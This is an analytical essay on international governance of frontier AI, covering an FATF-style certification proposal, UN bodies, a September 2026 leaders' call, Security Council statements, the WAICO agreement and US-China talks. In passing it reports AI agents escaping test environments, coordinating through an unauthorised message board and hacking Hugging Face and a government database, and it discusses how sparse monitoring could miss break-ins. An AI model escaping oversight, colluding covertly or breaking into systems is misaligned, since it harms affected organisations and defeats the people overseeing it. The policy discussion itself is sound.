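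There is better evidence that FATF listing changes laws than that it reduces crime. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But preliminary results in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* show terrorism still increasing in countries three years after they were listed, though countries with a growing terrorism problem may also be the most likely to be listed. An AI scheme could likewise lead many countries to pass new laws without making models much safer.

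### An invented country fails its audit

Suppose a country called Marland joins the IAIO and passes laws for the three kinds of licence that Trager and colleagues sketch. A developer needs one licence to train models with more than a certain amount of compute, and another for each model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips also need a licence.

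A Marland company applies to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With H100 chips at 40% use, that takes about 145,000 chip-days, or 72 days on 2,000 chips, so the company, the model and the data centre all need licences. Before training starts, the company tells the regulator which data, hardware and training procedures it will use, and it or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator can check that the run takes place on the declared hardware. It grants all three licences.

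Two years later the IAIO's auditors arrive. The 2023 paper does not list incident reporting among the licence duties, but this example assumes that the members have since added it. Developers must report serious incidents, and regulators must investigate them. Marland has copied this rule into its law word for word, but the auditors find that the company did not report two cases in which customers used its model to break into computer networks. The regulator learned of both from the newspapers, has one employee working on incidents and has never fined anyone. Marland therefore fails a test of whether its laws work, although it would pass a review of their text.

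The paper does not specify a grace period. If the IAIO followed FATF's practice, Marland would get an action plan and a deadline. If its parliament then refused to pay for more staff and the IAIO withdrew the certificate, member states would stop importing Marland's AI and products that contain it. Those that had also adopted the optional export controls would stop selling it advanced chips. The 2,000 chips it already has would keep working, and so would the model, including any copies abroad. The penalty would therefore fall mainly on the company's foreign sales and on its next, larger model.

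The import rule could also affect businesses outside the AI industry. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring that any AI involved in developing a product come from a certified jurisdiction. A Marland furniture maker that designs its chairs with the local model would lose its export markets too, and might lobby parliament to hire those inspectors. It might also switch to a foreign model, or conceal its use of the local one, since a customs officer cannot tell from a chair which model helped to design it. A banned airline cannot hide in this way because its planes have to land at foreign airports. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect export control methods will have to evolve.

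### Decertifying a large market

Marland is easy to punish because it needs other countries' chips and customers more than they need its models. The United States would be much harder to punish. Members that decertified it would have to give up most of the frontier models their own companies use, and could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. China would lose export markets, but a ban on chips would matter less as its own chip industry grows. The other members would have little control over advanced chips without the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

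Trager, Kreps and Harack reply in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme, and that their trade rules would then give others a reason to join. They suggest that the board could reserve places for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

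The paper's most original idea is to make enforcement a condition of certification. If France kept buying from Marland, France would lose its own certificate. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer to leave it to others. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it. But the paper concedes that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a key market left, others could follow, weakening or ending the scheme.

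These replies explain how a club could grow once it included a large market, but they give Washington and Beijing little reason to found one. Trager and colleagues wanted countries to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. They cite the convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944, as a precedent for this speed. Those governments met at President Roosevelt's invitation, and the present White House is unlikely to send a similar one. More than three years after the proposal, nobody has founded the IAIO.

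In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) proposes that the European Union lead instead, with a mandate limited to frontier risks. Bayer proposes controlling application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model, and suggests a special internet domain for licensed APIs. This would rely less on governments coercing each other, but it would do little about models that people download and run on their own machines.

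### Rules to audit against

An auditor needs a standard, and Trager and colleagues make their proposal conditional on enough international agreement about minimum rules. An IAIO founded now could check whether a regulator had qualified staff, received reports and imposed fines. Like an auditor of AI companies, it could not confirm that the approved models were safe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* illustrates what auditors could measure now. It grades countries on measures such as joint investigations with other states and rulings against foreign AI providers since 2024. For AI agents, its top tier requires permissions, oversight and traceability, along with evidence of regulatory action. These are useful signs of an active regulator, but they provide little information about the models.

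Secrecy makes some standards hard to write. Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP should then fall to 10²³, but explaining why would alert rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons, much as governments brief the IAEA on intelligence without revealing their sources. They admit this would be less persuasive. China would have particular reason to wonder whether an unexplained American proposal was about safety.

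### The military exemption

The scheme covers all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues excluded these systems because arms control is slow and because companies lead the field. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion. They hope that civilian rules will also make military AI safer, since armies use many of the same suppliers, and that experience with civilian monitoring will help later military agreements.

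This leaves a loophole. If Marland's army took over the company's next model, the IAIO could no longer monitor it, and the army could also take chips that Marland had bought while certified. Even counting such projects would be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* leaves out defence and national security because governments often do not publish their rules in those areas, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. An auditor without access to secret files would have the same problem.

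### Who pays for the regulators

A poor country would have to supervise a technology it had little part in developing, under rules that richer countries had largely written. Trager and colleagues would let it ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, so it would not need its own technical specialists, but it would still have to impose the penalties itself. They also want the IAIO or another body to share safe AI technology, and they want the board to include countries without frontier developers. Yet they are willing to give the leading AI states more influence, because those states might otherwise stay out.

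FATF's history suggests that this concern is justified. *Do Things Fall Apart* argues that its listing process is biased and affects developing countries disproportionately. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* names Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy and notes that FATF has listed none of them. The list has also included some richer places, and *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial supervisor (FIN-FSA), reports the removal of Monaco and Bulgaria. FATF has also begun to widen participation. FATF (2025) announced that Nigeria and Jamaica would join Kenya as guests at its October meeting. Nigeria had never attended as a guest before, although it had spent years carrying out reforms to satisfy FATF. Members took Nigeria off the grey list at the same meeting,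 according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025).

An AI scheme might be even harsher on countries without AI developers. They would have no AI exports to lose, but their universities and hospitals might need imported chips. To keep buying them, a government might have to pay for a regulator even though the country had no developers to oversee.

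## The United Nations process and the September 2026 call for an international institution

Most countries that follow FATF's rules have no vote on them, whereas all 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly. Governments without frontier developers therefore have good reason to want AI discussed at the UN. Since 2023 the UN has moved from asking experts for advice to running a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, neither of which can give orders to a developer. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider an institution that would do more than the panel and the conference.

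### From advice to institutions

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024, as GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* noted. The two most influential were an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The others included a global fund, an exchange for AI standards and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

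The advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one in 2024. Its members thought governments might later need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. A panel and a dialogue were also much easier to set up, because the General Assembly can create them with a resolution, whereas an agency with a right to inspect would need a treaty that each state ratifies. But the condition for creating an agency was vague, and no UN body is responsible for deciding when it has been met. By 2026, two of the body's members, Chesterman and Hall, had evidently decided that an agency was needed, though a weaker one than the report had described.

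Governments acted on the two main recommendations. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that provided for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

### A dialogue that cannot negotiate

The panel's 40 experts review existing research and present an annual report to the Dialogue. The resolution requires the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". So the panel can warn governments that current safety tests miss some dangerous behaviour, but it cannot tell them to ban models that fail a better test.

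The panel can also publish shorter briefs. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, says one brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief appeared in September, which is fast for the UN. However, the panel cannot compel companies to hand over records, so it depends on what developers and outside investigators choose to disclose.

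The Dialogue is a two-day annual meeting held alongside an existing summit. Governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups compare experience and discuss the panel's findings. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue is a "non-negotiating" forum, so participants cannot draft a treaty there. It relies on voluntary contributions because the General Assembly gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. The resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so governments have to discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere.

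Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University and whose paper received Norwegian funding, hoped that the Dialogue would produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap over its first two meetings. One annex would have contained a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. They pointed out that governments made progress on climate change and pandemics only after combining scattered initiatives into a single agreement with annexes. But they wanted a text that governments could negotiate, and the Dialogue is not allowed to negotiate one, so it could at most prepare material for talks elsewhere.

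The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The panel presented its first report, and the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued a non-binding summary of the discussions.

Two people who led the discussions on safety there were more positive. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, put the number of countries at 170 and say these countries found some common ground on how to begin governing AI. But they also list much that was still missing. They say the panel's scientists and the diplomats work separately, although the General Assembly created the two bodies together so that evidence would inform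 policy, and they want a formal channel between them. They also want a common safety baseline built from existing documents, including ISO standards and the Seoul commitments, and a trust fund to pay for participants from poorer countries.

Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the two bodies' creation, told Stokel-Walker that member states can review them only in 2027 or 2028. A review could give them "more teeth" to work on norms. Until then, Oweke expects the growing alarm about AI to change little at the UN itself. Any member state can propose a separate General Assembly resolution at any time, as the United States did with the first one on AI and China did soon afterwards.

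### What the September call asks for

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, did not wait for the review. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Støre texted Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, to ask for support, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Carney had an idea for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. On 21 September 2026, Støre and Stubb published a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It opens with recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems, then makes three demands.

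| Addressed to | Demand | What could make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks | National or EU law |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | National or EU law, plus agreements to share the reports |
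| UN member states | Build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution | A treaty |

The most specific demand is the one on companies, which calls for "mandatory" testing, but a company can make tests mandatory only for itself. If OpenAI delays a model because an evaluator finds a problem, a rival can release a similar one the next day. Governments would have to make the rule, yet the part addressed to them calls for common standards and incident reports and does not mention a law on testing. The signatories could all pass such laws at home without waiting for the UN.

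The call asks UN members only to "explore" an institution, so a government that commissioned a study and then dropped the idea would have done what it requests. The institution would be able to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only publishing a method that national evaluators may use. The call does not mention licences, a right of entry or penalties, and it asks for less than OpenAI's founders did in 2023.

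The third demand, convening states when AI reaches a threshold, is the most original. Suppose governments set the threshold at a model that can carry out AI research without human help, and a developer's internal tests showed that its newest model could do so. The developer would first have to report the result, or an evaluator with access would have to discover it. The institution would then judge whether the evidence was good enough to call a meeting. A developer that expected the meeting to delay its product would have a reason to test less thoroughly, or to interpret a borderline result as falling below the threshold. The third demand therefore depends on the first, which includes access for independent evaluators. The call also does not specify what the assembled states could decide. The IAEA's Board of Governors can at least judge a state's conduct against safeguards agreements.

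The vagueness probably helped attract signatures. A text that provided for inspectors and sanctions would have forced each government to decide how much access to give foreigners, and few would have decided within days. The drawback is that the signatories may not agree on what they have signed.

### Who signed and who did not

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One of the 22 was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries were:

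- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain;
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had still not joined. France had joined by 24 September, and the call remains open to other leaders.

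This group is broader than the usual group of rich democracies, but without the United States and China it accounts for few frontier models. Of the states that Chesterman and Hall had named as possible founders of an agency, only Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had signed by the day after the launch. In the same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to use the UK's coming presidency of the G20 to broker a global AI agreement, which suggests that his government may prefer a different forum to having none.

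Some signatories have more influence than their share of models suggests. The European Commission helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which sets binding requirements for developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe. The Netherlands has some control over ASML's chipmaking machines. Neither has said it would use this influence to bring about the institution, and a Dutch government that tried to withhold the machines would face strong pressure from Washington and ASML. Still, together they could offer something in a negotiation, unlike most groups that issue declarations.

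### The companies at the Security Council

On 23 September, two days after the launch, France used its Security Council presidency to hold a ministerial meeting on AI. In a Council debate on AI in September 2025, members had disagreed about whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed a new example of such risks, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

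Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, made the most far-reaching requests. He told members that AI agents had recently done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human", and that companies admitted the risks but offered no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also wanted governments to license frontier AI. Licensing would give a public authority the power to refuse permission, which none of the company executives proposed.

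Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast and accurate way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But under his proposals, laboratories would still decide whether to release a model unless a government made the standards compulsory.

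Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments. His proposal included global standards for testing the risks of misuse and loss of control, and countries would notify each other of incidents important to global security. Amodei's plan is closer to the September call than Altman's is because, like the call, it includes verification between states.

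Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents did, so that others could learn from attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July. He also warned against frightening language about AI and argued for more open-source tools to narrow the gap between a few powerful companies and everyone else. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, so it would benefit from wider use of open-source tools, but his request for records has merit regardless of that interest.

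All four wanted better reporting of incidents, as did the leaders who had signed the call. This is probably the easiest part of the agenda, because governments can set up a reporting system without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become, and the reports would give them evidence for judging that. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, likewise told Stokel-Walker that countries might be able to act together on detecting incidents and sharing information about them, because each would otherwise have to build its own surveillance system. A system that relied on companies to report their own failures would be much weaker, because the companies that hid the most would appear the safest.

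### What the Council can order

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members if it finds a threat to international peace, and it can require them to change their laws. In 2004, resolution 1540 obliged every state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council could in principle also require every state to license frontier developers or report serious incidents. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons would be a smaller step, because it would add to existing prohibitions.

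France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Most of this argument concerns people misusing models. It is less clear how the Council would treat a developer that accidentally lost control of a model, although the effects could cross borders just as quickly.

A binding resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom or France. The meeting showed that such a resolution was far off. The United States warned against any drift towards global governance, while China called for closer international cooperation. According to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's representative argued that states should decide on controls nationally and that international dialogue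 must rest on consensus. The French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN and to create a global mechanism. At least two permanent members would therefore probably veto a resolution that required licences or inspections.

The meeting was a briefing, at which members listen and make statements but do not vote on measures. Even a resolution would have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic only through American law. The Council also has no technical staff who could examine a model. It would have to rely on another body, as it relies on the IAEA for nuclear inspections, and no such body exists for frontier AI.

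### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At its close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted countries to develop it within a year.

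The timetable looks very optimistic. The UN took from 2023 to July 2026 to move from an advisory body to the first meeting of a forum that cannot negotiate. The next Dialogue, in May 2027, falls halfway through the year Guterres set, but its present mandate only allows it to discuss the framework. The General Assembly would need to open separate negotiations. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so another secretary-general will have to persuade governments to finish the work. Guterres did not specify whether the framework should be binding or who would carry out the independent oversight.

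The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, in language very close to that of the September call.

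For smaller countries, safety depends partly on capacity, including the ability to test AI systems in their own languages. The scientific panel stressed the value of such testing in a brief published the day before the summit. Models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and evaluators who test a model only in English will not find those failures. Universal membership therefore brings in information as well as votes, and countries can contribute that information without the agreement of the United States or China.

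### A hacked bank in Barbados

At the summit, somebody asked the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether a laboratory should pay for the damage if its AI agent breaks into a local bank, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to shut out that laboratory's models during an emergency. Mottley answered yes to both, allAfrica reported, and said that the power to stop using a product should be a condition of buying it.

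The UN could currently do little for that bank. The panel could describe the attack in a brief, and delegates could discuss it at the next Dialogue. Barbados could ask the Security Council for a meeting, but a permanent member could veto any measures. To get compensation, the bank would probably have to sue the developer or rely on help from the developer's government. The institution proposed in the September call might circulate a report of the attack to other countries, which could protect other banks, but the call does not provide for compensation or a kill switch.

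The case for the UN is that countries like Barbados have no better forum. Camelli and de Mooij found that 118 countries were excluded from the existing international initiatives on AI governance. More than 150 countries have no data centres for AI work. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue, about two-thirds of those present, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. The OECD and the G7 can act faster, but most of the people affected by their decisions live in countries without a vote there. Those countries could also withhold access to their markets. Barbados is too small a market to dictate terms to a developer, but developers would find it harder to refuse a condition of sale adopted by a hundred countries. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar suggestion to the summit, proposing that companies should have to accept a set of security principles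 before entering a market.

The first objection is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed after the Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams, and that AI develops faster than diplomats can reach a consensus. Smaller groups can move faster, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) appeared seven weeks after the September call. Guterres conceded in Bridgetown that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for a shift of power from states to companies. Lack of interest is no longer the obstacle, since 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier.

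A faster UN would still depend on the countries where the developers are based. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. Oweke called it "an extremely uphill task" to persuade the United States to give the UN a larger role. The other members could go ahead without it, as 122 countries did in 2017 when they adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty is in force, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A frontier AI treaty adopted in the same way would have more influence over non-members than the nuclear ban has over the nuclear powers, because it could set conditions for selling models in the countries that ratified it, but it could not open a data centre in Texas to inspectors or delay a training run there.

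## The United States, China and the new organisation in Shanghai

A frontier AI treaty would most need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, which have responded very differently to the idea of global rules. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China supports global governance through the UN, and in July it and 28 other states signed the founding agreement of an AI organisation in Shanghai. Yet within three days of Kratsios's speech, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents.

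### Why Washington refuses

Kratsios had appealed to sovereignty at the Council's earlier debate on AI, in September 2025, saying that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI and trusted sovereign nations instead of bureaucratic management. This is a reasonable objection to a General Assembly majority setting rules for companies in California. It is much weaker against a treaty, for which the president would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Other countries also have sovereignty to protect. The Barbadian parliament, for example, has no say in how an American laboratory tests an AI agent that could break into a bank in Barbados.

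American officials also told a UN dialogue in July 2026 that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That may be true of licences that delay a model for months, but a duty to report serious incidents would burden developers much less.

On 29 September, President Trump said the AI race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Asked about cooperating with China, he answered, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." This is probably the most serious obstacle to cooperation. A government that thinks it is ahead will see a shared limit as helping its rival, and if it later fell behind, the rival could refuse the limit for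 the same reason.

### A one-page accord for the companies

Trump made those remarks the same day he and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI.

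The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and should ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the findings.

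The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's monitoring software examines one in every thousand actions that its agents take. If the developer intended that rate, the auditor can report that the system works, even though the software would miss most break-ins. The report then goes to the board, and none of the four layers requires the board to show it to the government or to stop a model. A common standard for how much to monitor would make the audit far more informative.

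The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not say who might sit on it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei said after the meeting that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

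The administration is more comfortable with common rules when industry writes them. A 1995 act generally requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary, consensus-based bodies instead of their own where practical. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised UN bodies and others for promoting burdensome regulation, and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called for American officials to argue harder inside the standards bodies for approaches that favour innovation, and did not propose leaving them. The United States already has an advantage there because an American organisation runs the secretariat of SC 42. The administration's refusal of global governance therefore does not extend to ISO and IEC, whose standards are voluntary.

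### China's case for the UN

Beijing describes AI as a shared resource whose benefits rich countries might otherwise keep for themselves. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government plan that the state news agency Xinhua published in full, calls AI an "international public good". Chinese officials likewise say their country's low-cost, open-source models could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. These models could also make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology, much as American models make others dependent on the United States.

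On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position has required little of China so far, because no existing UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory or delay a Chinese model. A proposal from the other members for an inspectorate would be a better test of China's sincerity.

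### What the Shanghai agreement provides

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

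The agreement establishing WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai, enters into force only after three states have ratified it (Article 15), according to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has analysed the text article by article. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for Europe's standards bodies, lists 37 "member states", including eight that joined after the ceremony. But at least five of those eight (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) only signed the agreement, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

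Article 2 gives WAICO four aims: make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the AI divide, and address risks collectively. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. It would match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build their own capacity, encourage joint research and open-source software, and work with the UN and other international organisations. It would also "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

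A Council of the member states would make decisions and a Secretariat would carry them out. China would have one vote and no veto. The Council would consider fair regional representation when electing its chair, and could create subsidiary bodies and admit observers.

Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and the Council must exhaust every effort to reach consensus before it votes. A decision then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 29 original signatories ratified, the quorum would be 20, and a decision at a meeting of 20 would take 14 votes. (Magliveras says 13, but that is slightly less than two-thirds.) If only three states ratified, two would make a quorum, and both would normally have to agree, since one vote of two is only half. One vote could carry a decision, as Magliveras worries, only if the other state abstained and the Council, like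 the UN General Assembly, did not count abstentions as votes. Magliveras is right that three members would be far too small a base for a world organisation.

Members would pay annual dues on a scale derived from that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of contribution and another for the least developed countries. The Council could also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided it did not distort WAICO's purposes (Article 9). This safeguard is weak because a company that sells AI to the members could help fund the organisation that coordinates their rules on AI, and the Council would have to decide whether the money was distorting those purposes.

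Any state may apply to join WAICO, and any member may leave with a year's written notice. A departing member must still pay the dues it owes, which is the clearest obligation in the articles Magliveras discusses. None of those articles gives WAICO the power to license models, inspect developers or punish a member that ignores its advice.

Magliveras nevertheless thinks WAICO could produce "hard law" through legally binding principles and guidelines, without another treaty. This seems optimistic, because an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, expressly or by clear implication, and it is hard to read a power to bind governments into a duty to align, coordinate and share. Many members would also object, including Russia, which wants AI controls to stay national.

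WAICO could have more influence through technical standards, because it would not need to make binding decisions. Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays, and WAICO's matching service introduces it to a Chinese supplier. If the ministry writes the Chinese standard that the product already meets into the contract, that standard binds the supplier. If ministries in twenty other countries did the same, a rival supplier would have to meet the Chinese standard to compete, although the Council had never voted on it. The ministries could instead name an ISO and IEC standard, which Chinese experts would have helped to write. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards, and much may depend on contracts like these.

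### Three countries on both lists

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population, but their national totals add up to closer to 40%. Most of the countries are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Iran, but no member of the European Union or the G7.

Some countries have supported both Chinese and Western initiatives, so the world is not splitting neatly into two camps. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, and in September it backed the call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership in establishing the organisation. Kenya and South Africa also signed the agreement and backed the call.

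Supporting both makes sense for a country without frontier developers. WAICO offers it training and technology, while the signatories of the September call are asking for safety tests on models that it will probably have to import. Neither group has yet penalised a country for supporting the other. Supporting both would become harder if WAICO members agreed to buy systems that meet Chinese standards while the signatories required evaluations that Chinese developers refused to accept. For now, these three governments could at least carry proposals from one group to the other.

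### A warning channel without a threshold

At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The system would cover incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry later described an exchange at that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

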